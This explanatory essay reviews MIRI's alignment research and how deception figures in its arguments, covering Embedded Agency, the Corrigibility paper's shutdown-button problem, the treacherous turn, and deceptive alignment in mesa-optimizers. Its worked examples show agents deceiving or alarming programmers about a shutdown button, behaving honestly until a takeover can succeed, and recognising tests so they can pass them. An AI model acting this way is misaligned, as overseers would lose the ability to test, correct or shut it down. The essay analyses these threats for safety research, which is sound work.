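In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default. Soares gave two analogies for what a theory of alignment might do for AI capabilities. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes computers safer to rely on but no faster, and MIRI would want to publish similar results widely. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that recognise cats in photographs, though it can't do this by itself. Soares couldn't tell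 in advance which of the two an insight would resemble.

The private work included software, much of it written in Haskell, and a search for foundations of optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Soares said that anyone who wasn't excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited about this work either. Because the work was secret, outsiders had little to judge it by except the researchers' own sense of progress. But Yudkowsky and Soares later came to feel that their alignment research had failed.

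### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, applied the same thinking to MIRI's list of problems. The paper grew out of a series of illustrated posts from late 2018 and compares two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself. AIXI is a good theory of an agent like Alexei.

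Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channel between herself and her surroundings, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can examine and improve herself, and she consists of the same material as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei. They divided the task into four problems, which cover the whole of the 2014 agenda and add one topic:

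| Problem | What Emmy has to do | Place in the 2014 agenda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory | Compare actions when her choice is itself a fact about the world | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | Model a world too large to fit in her head | Realistic world-models and logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | Create a smarter successor that still serves her goals | Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification |
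| Subsystem alignment | Keep her own parts from working against her | No topic of its own |

Garrabrant had already put logical uncertainty under world-models that March, in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). The larger change was to robust delegation. In the agenda, giving a system the right goals and being able to correct it were separate from HRAD. "Embedded Agency" treats them as the same kind of problem as an AI trusting its successor, because in each case a less intelligent agent has to rely on a more intelligent one.

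The five-and-ten problem is Emmy's equivalent of the cannonball. It is a worked example of the misleading proofs that Löb's theorem makes possible. Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and she cares only about money. Suppose she is a program that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking the $5 gets me *x*, and taking the $10 gets me *y*". If she finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. Let *P* be the statement that taking the $5 gets her $5 and taking the $10 gets her nothing.

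1. If her logic proves *P*, a long enough search will find the proof, and she will take the $5.
2. She then does not take the $10, so anything that begins "if she takes the $10" counts as true. *P* is therefore true.
3. Her logic can follow the first two steps, so it proves that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, her logic proves *P*. She finds the proof and takes the $5.

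Searching longer doesn't help Emmy, because it makes her more likely to find the proof. Ordinary probabilities have a related problem. If Emmy is certain that she won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that she does take it is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Any child would take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant asked how real agents do this, given that they too can know things about their own behaviour. They thought the example showed that the usual concepts of choice and belief work for Alexei but not for Emmy. They did not expect a robot to lose money this way, or an AI system to fail because it was "bad at counterfactuals". But they thought future developers who used the usual concepts to build powerful systems would be in a bad position, and they doubted that ordinary AI research would clarify those concepts.

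MIRI's researchers said their work differed from most alignment research as science differs from engineering. An engineer works backwards from what a system has to do, while they started from whatever confused them and worked forwards. *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the conclusion to MIRI's original series, noted that researchers had generally justified studying such problems by the risk from AI, but it presented them as an intellectual puzzle instead. Curiosity was not the researchers' ultimate reason for the work, but they thought it made people recheck assumptions that someone in a hurry for a practical result would rely on.

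The paper shows convincingly that existing theories of rational choice don't describe an agent like Emmy, but not that safe AI depends on a better theory. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledged that they had not gone into that argument, and noted that evolution produced human brains without any such theory.

### An older reason with a new name

The word "deconfusion" was new in 2018, but MIRI had been giving much the same reason for years. The agenda referred to the conceptual tools that designers would need, and in 2013 Fallenstein had hoped for insights that would lead to further insights.

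The rocket comparison was older too. MIRI's 2015 essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* distinguishes three jobs in a Moon mission: building a rocket that doesn't explode, choosing where to land, and working out how to get there. MIRI compared its own research to the last of these. The essay began as an attempt to rework an early draft of Yudkowsky's dialogue. The LessWrong version already contains the joke about adding up tiny vectors, as well as MIRI's denial that it was picturing a particular AI system that fails for lack of a theory of logical uncertainty.

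In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that any technique people could use in a safe AI would probably have a very simple core, which someone could explain in three paragraphs. He expected most of the research's benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open, and from the simpler properties of the solutions. He thought the complicated parts would not carry over to real systems.

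MIRI's agenda had tied its problems to particular failures when it warned about flawed decision theories. In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant explicitly declined to do the same with theirs. They kept the more general of MIRI's two earlier reasons and relied much less on the more specific one, as Bensinger did that year.

### Four possible payoffs

"Understanding agents better" could mean several things. Issa Rice tried to separate them in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), and Rice and Manheim later expanded his list to four:

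| Claimed payoff | Who has claimed it | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Incidental utility:* the research helps with some safety problems but need not come first | Wei Dai, about decision theory | It may also make AI more capable |
| *Deconfusion:* clearer concepts help people avoid, find and fix problems | Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and Demski | Other research may clear up more, and vague concepts may not help with real systems |
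| *Precise specification:* an exact theory lets people design at least one safe system from scratch | Demski expects that this will be possible | Good reasoning may have no exact theory |
| *Prediction:* an exact theory tells people roughly what any agent will do | The researcher John Wentworth, but apparently nobody at MIRI | Such a theory is even less likely to exist |

MIRI's texts mostly support the second claim, but their examples often suggest the third. Rice pointed out that the 2018 update counts the improved conversations about AI risk as deconfusion, so deconfusion can't require an exact theory. But MIRI's favourite precedents, such as Turing, Shannon and Maxwell, all produced exact theories. A reader who took these precedents literally would expect far more than Soares promised, since he mentioned in passing that most of his colleagues did not expect solutions to the alignment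 problem to "compress nearly so well as calculus or Maxwell's equations".

Rice and Manheim also say that HRAD deserves priority over other technical research only if research on making machine-learning systems safe is unlikely to succeed and at least one of the last three payoffs is achievable. HRAD would therefore lose its priority if the machine-learning work looked promising, even if HRAD were still useful. One commenter on Rice's post thought this framed the choice too narrowly. The commenter argued that if safe AI needs many pieces of research, HRAD could deserve priority because few others are doing it and it might help with the remaining pieces.

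Shah objected that a theory of ideal agents has to improve people's understanding of machine learning, which then has to improve their understanding of a powerful AI system. He thought imprecise theories could remain useful across only one such step. Another commenter argued that an exact theory is valuable because people can measure how far reality departs from it. Beth's theorem about a vacuum is useful because an engineer with the right mechanics can estimate how much the air will push a rocket off course. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how far a neural network departs from AIXI.

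The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection. He strongly favoured conceptual work and thought imprecise theories of intelligence were worth having, but he didn't see why anyone should look for them through precise mathematics. He wanted HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. This objection is difficult for MIRI because there are many ways to pursue the goal of becoming less confused.

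### Whether intelligence is like momentum

Ngo had started a long dispute in 2018 by comparing intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment. Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He thought intelligence was more like fitness, and that his scepticism about MIRI's research was closely tied to this. His main evidence was that people, animals and neural networks all reason in messy ways.

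Some readers replied that biologists do study fitness mathematically, and that a messy brain does not rule out a simple theory. Learning theory, for example, can put an upper limit on the errors of some programs without describing their internal details. Another reader doubted that the best methods would be simple. The textbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Faster methods take about *n*²·⁸ and *n*²·⁴ steps, and each is more complicated than the last. The reply was that a simple method still exists if a slower one is acceptable.

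That would be enough for precise specification, which needs only one good design. Someone made a similar point about birds. A full explanation of how they fly is extremely complicated, but people can build faster flying machines without it. Companies would still need a reason to choose the simpler design.

Another reader imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets move in circles and the other saying that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the right laws. Ngo answered that this works for planets because their motion happens to be easy to formalise, and that people who study what makes a company succeed learn more from experiments than from elegant equations. Some years later he said he had come to hold something very close to the view he had criticised.

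Demski thought the dispute missed his reasons. He worked on these problems because he was still confused, and because AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless" while people were so confused about intelligence and agency. He didn't believe there was one true rationality or decision theory to find. He later said that intelligence probably was more like fitness, but that biologists still want to understand fitness. Shah replied that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, even if fitness is interesting.

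Shah then listed three beliefs MIRI seemed to hold: that people could learn more about ideal agents, that this would help them build AI systems they understood better, and that they could do so in time to affect real systems. Demski agreed with the first and partly with the second, but not with the third. He said it was closest to his view that AI built by current methods was so likely to end badly that he saw no better way to reduce the risk than this research. His case for the research therefore depended more on how bad the alternatives were than on finding a theory as exact as mechanics.

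## Where deception appears in the 2013–2018 case and what depends on it

Deception comes up on the first page of MIRI's 2014 agenda, and a paper its researchers presented the next month treats it as a central problem. But in most of its texts from 2013 to 2018, MIRI uses deception to argue against alternatives to its research, such as having people supervise the AI or having AI systems do the research themselves. It rarely uses deception to argue for studying decision theory or logic in particular.

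### The passages in the agenda

Both editions of the agenda open with an argument that most goals would give a superintelligent agent a reason to deceive people:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.
2. People are using resources that the agent could take, so by default it has an incentive to take them.
3. The agent won't have a human sense of fairness or compassion unless somebody gives it one.
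4. Most goals therefore put the agent in conflict with people. This gives it an incentive to deceive or manipulate its operators, and to resist when they try to change it.

Soares and Fallenstein take the first step from a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the last. They use the argument to explain why the wrong goal would be dangerous, but they don't connect the danger to any of the four HRAD topics. A few paragraphs later, they place the incentive to deceive under error tolerance, not HRAD. They "argue" in the 2014 edition that smarter-than-human systems would have this incentive by default, but in the later edition they "expect" it. The later wording is more accurate because the agenda mostly relies on other people's arguments for the claim.

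The HRAD section mentions deception only once, in its discussion of realistic world-models. Soares and Fallenstein object there that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence favours agents that seize control of their own observations. They argue that punishing an agent whenever it tries this would only encourage it to deceive and pacify its programmers until it was strong enough to win.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 days to run. It earns 1 point a day for honest work and would earn 10 a day if it controlled the reward signal. If failed attempts carry no penalty, it tries to seize control on the first day, and its programmers see it trying. So they introduce a penalty of 3,000 points for each failure. An attempt on the first day has a 20% chance of success, so the expected penalty is 2,400 points. Succeeding that day would earn only 900 points more than succeeding a hundred days later. If the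 agent expects its chances to reach 95% by then, it works honestly for a hundred days before it tries, so the programmers lose their early warning even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

This objection to punishment depends entirely on deception. If agents never hid their intentions, programmers could keep correcting them until the attempts stopped. But the research topic would still matter, because the diamond maker would have no way to find carbon in its model of the world.

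Deception comes up most in the section on error tolerance. People can correct a present-day system by turning it off and editing its code. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a superintelligent system could acquire new hardware, change its own software and create other agents, and its programmers might then have little control over it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system with no incentive to escape, manipulate or deceive, rather than one that tries and fails.

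They mentioned two other approaches, reliable containment and "domesticity", which means giving the system an incentive to have little effect on the world. Domesticity is hard to define because the system's memory is part of the physical world, and anything the system tells its programmers will influence what they do.

### Whether AI systems could do the research

The agenda leaves out problems that people can safely delegate to AI systems. Both editions allow that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the work of designing safer ones, provided that people can trust the results. They give different reasons for thinking that people can't delegate MIRI's own topics:

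| | 2014 edition | Later edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error tolerance | An agent with an incentive to deceive can't be trusted with it | The same |
| Decision theory and logical uncertainty | People know too little, even for an indirect approach | An agent with an incentive to deceive can't be trusted with any AI problem |
| Any crucial task | People should understand a task before they delegate it | The same |

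The 2014 edition thus gives different reasons for different topics. In the later edition, Soares and Fallenstein dropped the passage about insufficient knowledge and extended the warning about deception to every AI problem.

Taken literally, the new warning also covers computer vision. Yet the text immediately adds that a capable automated engineer could make robust contributions to computer vision and language processing. These statements are consistent only if that engineer has no incentive to deceive. So the wider warning is about which AI systems to trust, and it can't serve as a criterion for choosing research topics because it doesn't distinguish between problems.

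The remaining reason for distinguishing decision theory from computer vision is that people have to understand a task before they delegate it. This reason doesn't depend on deception, since even a perfectly honest system could give a good answer to the wrong question.

The wider warning also gives a reason, which Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss, to put error tolerance ahead of HRAD. If deception is what prevents people from delegating decision theory, they should first work out how to build a system with no incentive to deceive. That system could then help with decision theory. By the 2014 edition's reasoning, solving error tolerance would not have been enough, because people would still have known too little about decision theory to judge the system's work.

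By the time the revised agenda came out as a book chapter in 2017, deception had therefore become a published reason not to delegate any of the agenda's topics, but not a reason to choose those topics over others.

### An agent with a shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (2015), the agenda's supporting paper on error tolerance, made deception a central premise. Soares and Fallenstein wrote it with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

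Suppose an agent maximises a utility function *U* and learns that its programmers meant to give it *V* instead. Replacing *U* with *V* would lead the agent to produce less *U* in future, so it has a reason to prevent the change, even though it understands what they intended. One way to prevent it is to convince them that it already has *V* as its goal. In an extreme case, this leads to a treacherous turn.

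Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

They thought that failure to produce corrigible agents would be reason enough to abandon a project.

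They rejected two simple solutions. The first was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it would keep learning from people. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and assume they can stop it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants would satisfy people more. It resists when people try to turn it off, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies them and expects that turning it off would leave them less satisfied by its measure.

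The other proposal was to add penalties for deception. An agent with such penalties still benefits if its programmers have false beliefs, so it looks for ways to cause them that fall outside the definition of "deception". Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search would probably fail. They compared adding the penalties to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread, to counteract the heating coil.

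To study a simple version of the problem, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if the programmers press the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and it should build only agents that also obey the button.

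At first sight, it seems enough to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button. But the size of the reward matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a press if the agent works normally, and it can pay 1 point to change that chance. With some invented numbers, the expected scores are:

| First action | Score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Total if shutdown pays 0 | Total if it pays 10 | Total if it pays 20 |
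| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 | **10** | 15 |
| Reassure the programmers falsely | 9 | 10% | **8.1** | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the programmers | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | **18.9** |

If the reward is below 7.75, the agent does best by deceiving its programmers so that they leave the button alone. If it is above 10.25, the agent does best by frightening them into pressing it, and Soares and colleagues warned that it might do real harm to frighten them. The safe range narrows as the agent loses fewer points by manipulating them. If it lost 0.1 points instead of 1, the reward would have to be between about 9.78 and 10.03. A reward in the safe range may not stay there, because the agent's prospects change. For instance, it might win a lottery and then have much more to lose by shutting down.

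Armstrong's *utility indifference* adjusts the reward automatically. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal score, *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it gets a score for shutting down properly, *U*ₛ, plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

E means the expected value. The correction adds the utility the agent expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is then the same with or without a press, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of one. In the table, working normally would have a utility of 10 and both manipulations would have a utility of 9, whatever the utility of shutting down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the same aim and adds that the agent should want to keep the switch working, even if it can rewrite itself.

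Soares and colleagues' version of the method doesn't achieve this. Suppose the agent is writing software for some building machinery, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button lowers its score from 10 to 9.99. The agent leaves that feature out. It would do so however low *U*ₛ is when the machines keep running after a shutdown, because the correction compensates the agent for the loss.

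The method also gives the agent a strange reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it can build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction raises the expected score with a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands.

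Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", a fault David Lewis found in evidential decision theory, and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. Here, the danger of deception does lead towards an HRAD topic. Removing the incentive to deceive may require corrigible agents, and building those may require a theory of counterfactuals. MIRI could have used this as an argument for decision theory, but neither edition of the agenda does. The argument would also have been incomplete, because Soares and colleagues thought the problem with the machinery was more fundamental and harder to fix.

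The mathematics doesn't depend on deceit. The same table could describe an agent that locks the control-room door, because the action only has to require the agent to give up some utility and change the chance that someone presses the button. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents the results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. Deceit matters most while an agent is too weak to resist openly, because people can still correct the agent if it reveals its goal, but may not try if it hides that goal.

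MIRI left the shutdown problem unsolved, and work on it continued after 2018. *The shutdown problem* proves further theorems, and *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes agents whose goal is to shut down.

### The treacherous turn as an objection to testing

Bostrom used the treacherous turn to argue that good behavior in confinement is not a reason to trust an AI. A clever enough unfriendly AI will also behave well there so that people let it out.

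Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a test exposes 90% of unsafe systems that don't hide their behaviour. After one clean test, the chance that the system is safe is 91%. After two independent clean tests, it is 99%. If half of all unsafe systems recognise the tests and pass them on purpose, the chance that the system is safe is about 65% after one clean test and 66% after two, and it never exceeds 67%, however many tests the system passes.

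The limit would be the same if half of all unsafe systems failed only under conditions that the tests left out, but the tester could then make progress by thinking of more conditions. A system that recognises tests may pass the additional ones too. Deception therefore strengthens MIRI's argument about testing, which already follows from context change.

Arbital's page on context disasters gives deception a similar place. It answers an objection, as summarised by the philosopher John Danaher, that careful testing in a restricted environment should ensure that an AI is friendly before anyone releases it. Arbital lists five ways in which this could fail:

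- The project in the lead may be careless.
- Alignment may be so hard that no system passes a proper test, and somebody eventually lowers the standard.
- The AI may influence the world through the people who watch it, or become capable sooner than they expect.
- It may lose its good properties when it rewrites itself.
- The same way of making decisions may give good results in a weak system and bad ones in a strong one.

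A treacherous turn is one of three versions of the last item on the list. Deception might also help an AI influence the people who watch it, but the rest of the list doesn't depend on deception.

Yudkowsky had described the failure without any deceit by the AI in a 2008 book chapter, which also used the example of an AI that values smiles. In their argument about testing, Soares and Fallenstein cited this chapter for the claim that a misaligned system could do catastrophic damage.

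Deception had a limited part in Yudkowsky's 2016 talk at Stanford on why alignment is hard. His three sample problems were how to limit an agent's impact, how to keep its goals stable when it modifies itself, and how to give it a button that suspends it. The button problem most directly involves an incentive to influence people. By 2018, Demski and Garrabrant were also applying the treacherous turn to a system's own parts. In its section on subsystems, "Embedded Agency" considers an optimiser that forms during training and behaves well only until people put the system to use. This links deception to a research problem more directly than the agenda did, which had no such topic.

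### Why Yudkowsky distrusted human supervision

In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky argued against relying on people to supervise an AI, on the grounds that it would manipulate them. In MIRI's transcript, he imagines a critic who says that nobody has to solve the basic philosophical problems because people will stay in the loop, and he answers, "You're doomed, it will manipulate you". He calls manipulation a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that it is useful for almost any final goal. For example, an AI that only wanted paperclips would still need to know how to fool people, since they would try to stop it.

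He wanted to know exactly what problem an AI was solving, and to be able to make strong statements that it wasn't manipulating anyone. This is the clearest case in the conversation where the risk of deception is a reason to do foundational research. If people can't safely supervise an AI they don't understand, they have to understand it before they supervise it.

Amodei suggested ways to make supervision safer. Karnofsky had compared a safe AI to Google Maps, which proposes a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Amodei imagined an AI that printed out possible steps and their likely results. Its designers would limit how much it remembered between steps, or how many rounds of feedback it could have before they changed the design. Yudkowsky answered that whatever led the AI to manipulate people once would lead it to do so again after a reset.

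Yudkowsky's main example involved less deceit than one might expect. People ask an AI for a facility that makes proteins, so that they can cure malaria. The code it gives them also contains a small AI, labelled "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". The first AI doesn't hide the small one, but doesn't think it important enough to mention, and its explanation is too hard for anyone to follow. Amodei thought people would notice, because the first AI's predictions with and without the small AI would start to differ. Yudkowsky replied that someone might already have stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead, believing this was safer.

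Steinhardt asked why people couldn't just ask an AI what the world would be like in twenty years. Yudkowsky imagined it answering that tiny machines would have consumed the Earth, and adding a twenty-page explanation. Amodei said he would reject the plan and turn the AI off. Yudkowsky then asked what he would do if the AI said that turning it off would lead to the same result. Amodei replied that he would need to be very confident in the AI's honesty before he believed that. Steinhardt added that, without such confidence, using the AI as a source of answers was already dangerous.

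Yudkowsky's case therefore rests on two difficulties, that a superintelligent system might mislead its supervisors and that they might not understand it even if it didn't. Without deception, supervision looks considerably more promising, though people would still have to find the important sentence in the twenty pages. Amodei's and Steinhardt's replies also suggest working on making AI systems honest and their plans readable, as an alternative to decision theory.

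### The arguments without deception

Removing deception from each argument shows how much of MIRI's case relied on it. In the table, "still follows" means only that removing deception does not weaken the argument. The objections in the earlier sections still apply.

| Argument | Without deception | What still supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good test results are not enough | Still follows | Untested conditions and the cost of a failure |
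| Researchers should first look for a solution in principle | Still follows | Missing concepts, such as how to find carbon in a model of the world |
| A flawed decision theory could make an otherwise aligned system misbehave | Still follows | The system's own faulty reasoning |
| Designers need a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty | Still follows | Almost all of the system's reasoning will be of this kind |
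| People can't delegate decision theory (2014 edition) | Still follows | People know too little to state the task or judge the result |
| People can't delegate decision theory (later edition) | Weakened | The need to understand a task before delegating it |
| Self-modifying systems need a sound basis for trusting successors | Still follows | The obstacle arises between honest agents with the same goals |
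| Systems with opaque reasoning will have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe | Weakened | The goals are still unreadable, but more likely to show up before it is too late |
| Researchers should reduce their confusion about agents | Still follows | People can't yet state the problem precisely |
| Alignment has to work on the first critical try, even in a gradual takeoff | Weakened | Earlier tests can't fully reproduce the critical situation |
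| Human supervision can't replace theory | Weakened | People may not understand the AI's plans |
| Punishment won't stop an agent from seizing its reward | Fails | Nothing, if repeated correction works |
| People need research on removing the incentive to deceive | Fails | Nothing, although open resistance to correction still needs research |

The two that fail are not arguments for decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection. Punishment is relevant to realistic world-models only as a possible way around the problem, and research on removing incentives to deceive is part of error tolerance.

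Taylor's argument about opaque reasoning is harder to classify. It doesn't require a subsystem to hide its goal, but it does assume that people wouldn't find and fix a wrong goal in time to prevent a catastrophe. They might miss it because the context changes, as in the example of human evolution, or because the subsystem hides it. If subsystems couldn't hide their goals, more of the wrong goals would appear as bad behaviour during training, when programmers could still respond.

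The table only removes the assumption of deception. Supposing that AI systems are always honest is a harder test for MIRI's case, and it would weaken even the argument from context change. The system can't warn anyone early on, but once it has harmful new options, it expects a result that people would hate. An honest system would admit this if somebody asked at the right moment and gave it time to answer. People could then make a rule of questioning each system before giving it more power.

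That rule would be very useful and might reveal many failures that tests had missed. But it would not help with questions that people didn't think to ask or answers they couldn't understand. It also would not help if a system was honestly mistaken about the effects of its own plans or the trustworthiness of its successor. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection dealt with mistakes of this kind.

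### The case for reading the whole agenda as a response to deception

Someone could object that this test separates the parts of the agenda too neatly. Soares and Fallenstein describe the incentive to deceive at the start. They then write that people must take care not to build systems that behave this way by default, and they introduce the three challenges only after that. On this reading, all three challenges are responses to the danger of deception, and Soares and Fallenstein didn't have to repeat it under each heading.

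HRAD fits this reading quite well. People can avoid giving an agent an incentive to deceive them by giving it goals that agree with their own, but first they have to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it. On this reading, HRAD would be a prerequisite for honest AI. A reader who had just learned that most capable systems would have reasons to mislead their operators might also take the argument about testing as a warning that systems could deceive their testers, even though the argument's example is a circuit.

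This reading explains the order of the introduction, and it may be right that honest AI requires HRAD. But the introduction claims separately that most goals conflict with human interests and that this conflict gives an agent reasons to deceive. The case for HRAD depends only on the first claim. If a superintelligent agent openly took everyone's resources and nobody could stop it, people would have just as much reason to wish they had known how to build an agent that reliably pursued better goals.

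The rest of the 2014 edition also counts against reading deception as the reason behind every topic, because Soares and Fallenstein separately explain why people couldn't delegate decision theory. The later edition supports that reading better, since it extends the warning about deception to every AI problem. But its sections on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection argue from the risk of faulty reasoning and never mention deception.

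Someone who became convinced in 2014 that AI systems would never deceive anyone could therefore have kept all four HRAD topics. They would have had less reason to hurry, though, because they could have hoped to learn much more by questioning the first general AI systems.

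## Later appeals to deception and whether they were after the fact

After 2018, MIRI's researchers and their collaborators wrote more about how an AI system might come to deceive people. A critic could call these later appeals post hoc, meaning that MIRI had chosen its theoretical research for other reasons and found a more persuasive one afterwards. The charge could mean any of three things:

- Nobody at MIRI used the argument from deception before 2019.
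- MIRI's researchers used it earlier, but it did not support HRAD.
- It was part of the case from the start, and they gave it more weight as time went on.

Judging these charges requires knowing what each later text was arguing for when it cited deception. Someone can accept that deception makes alignment hard, and even that people will get only one try, without concluding that they should study decision theory or logic.

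### How training could produce a deceptive system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considered what happens if training produces a neural network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The paper called such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term its authors hoped would replace "optimization daemon". MIRI supported the research, and Scott Garrabrant was one of the five authors.

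The network's goal may differ from the one that training rewards. Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it may head for some other red object instead. The agent would then fail because the context changed, without having deceived anyone.

In *deceptive alignment*, the network knows what training rewards but has a different goal. It behaves as training requires so that its own goal survives. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could happen only if the network:

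- has a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment to its own settings;
- knows that training is selecting for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is;
- expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

Their example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B during training, the training process permanently changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three.

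This robot knows which run it is in. A robot that doesn't know can still gain by choosing at random. If it goes to B with a probability of 60% on each run, it will reach B about 1.13 times on average, compared with once if it always goes there. But it has only a 16% chance of getting through both training runs without revealing its goal. Training would catch most robots like this, so the danger depends heavily on whether a system can recognise a test.

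Hubinger and colleagues listed clues a system might use to tell whether it was in training, such as a simulated environment, the length of a run or the lack of good opportunities to act against its programmers. They doubted that developers could remove every clue, since people usually want a system to solve problems it has not met in training.

Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons for thinking deceptive alignment likely and reasons for thinking it unlikely. A deceptive network has to spend some of its computation looking for opportunities to defect, so training that penalises slow computation should make deception less likely. But a deceptive network can infer what training rewards from its surroundings instead of storing all of this internally, so training that favours compact networks might favour deception. Once the network behaves perfectly, training also puts little pressure on its goal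 to change. They called their work "still only speculative".

Their account makes alignment look harder, because more training on the right objective may teach a network to imitate the right goal without adopting it. It gives less support to the single-shot framing, because they described a scenario of Christiano's in which early failures could be catastrophic but would probably be recoverable. In that scenario, the worst danger comes later, when the world relies on so many automated systems that it can't recover if they fail together.

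As remedies, they discussed methods for finding out whether a network is optimising anything and, if so, what. Formal verification might also help, but nobody had formally specified optimisation in a way that a verifier could check. This is the closest they came to arguing for MIRI's kind of theory. The missing theory would explain what it means for a trained network to have a goal. That question is much closer to the problem of subsystems in "Embedded Agency" than to logical uncertainty or the Löbian obstacle.

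### What makes the first try critical

Yudkowsky gave a much broader list of dangers in 2022. MIRI's edited version, *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, has 36 numbered points about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Only about half a dozen explicitly mention deceiving or fooling people.

Yudkowsky wrote that practically all the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He expected new problems at that point because a more capable system has more options, and because a rapid gain in capability could break many safeguards at once. This argument doesn't require the system to be dishonest, and it is largely the one he made in 2013.

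Yudkowsky's example of a problem that appears late was a system that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If the problems of superintelligence naturally appear in some order and this one is in the middle, about half of the others will appear only after it. By then, people can't rely on the system's behaviour to learn anything it has reason to hide, including how intelligent it is. Deception therefore makes it harder to prepare for the critical try, though the try is critical for other reasons.

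Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they distinguished the time before an AI has a real opportunity to betray people from the time after. Lessons from before apply afterwards only if people have a correct theory of how the AI's mind changes in between, and they can't test that theory beforehand. The argument also applies to an AI that sincerely meant well while it was weak, although "betray" suggests deceit.

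The supplement's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives a reason to expect such a change. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that an AI that learns to seem friendly would probably not become deeply friendly, just as an AI that learns to predict birds does not become a bird. Its apparent friendliness might not last once it invented technology that gave it new options. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Soares also discussed the difference between an AI's superficial helpfulness and its underlying motives.

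Adler's review, which has the same title as the book, began with the book's comparison to space probes. Engineers can only approximate conditions on Mars until a craft enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because of something its designers had not anticipated. Muehlhauser had compared AI to a Mars robot for much the same purpose in 2013, and neither comparison involves deceit.

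Karnofsky, who had questioned MIRI's priorities in that conversation, later described a related problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He compared people to King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each of his daughters before he gave up the throne. An AI may behave well, without pretending, while people are in control, but they still can't cleanly test what it would do with an opportunity to take over.

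These arguments keep changed conditions as the main support for the single-shot framing. Deception strengthens it by making rehearsals less reliable.

### Why Soares expected training against deception to fail

Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* in March 2023 after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think they could simply train an AI not to deceive people. He had the impression that others considered deception more central than he did, since he thought it was important mainly as an example of some broader problems in alignment. He worried that readers would think he was fixated on deception, as some apparently thought he was on mathematical proofs.

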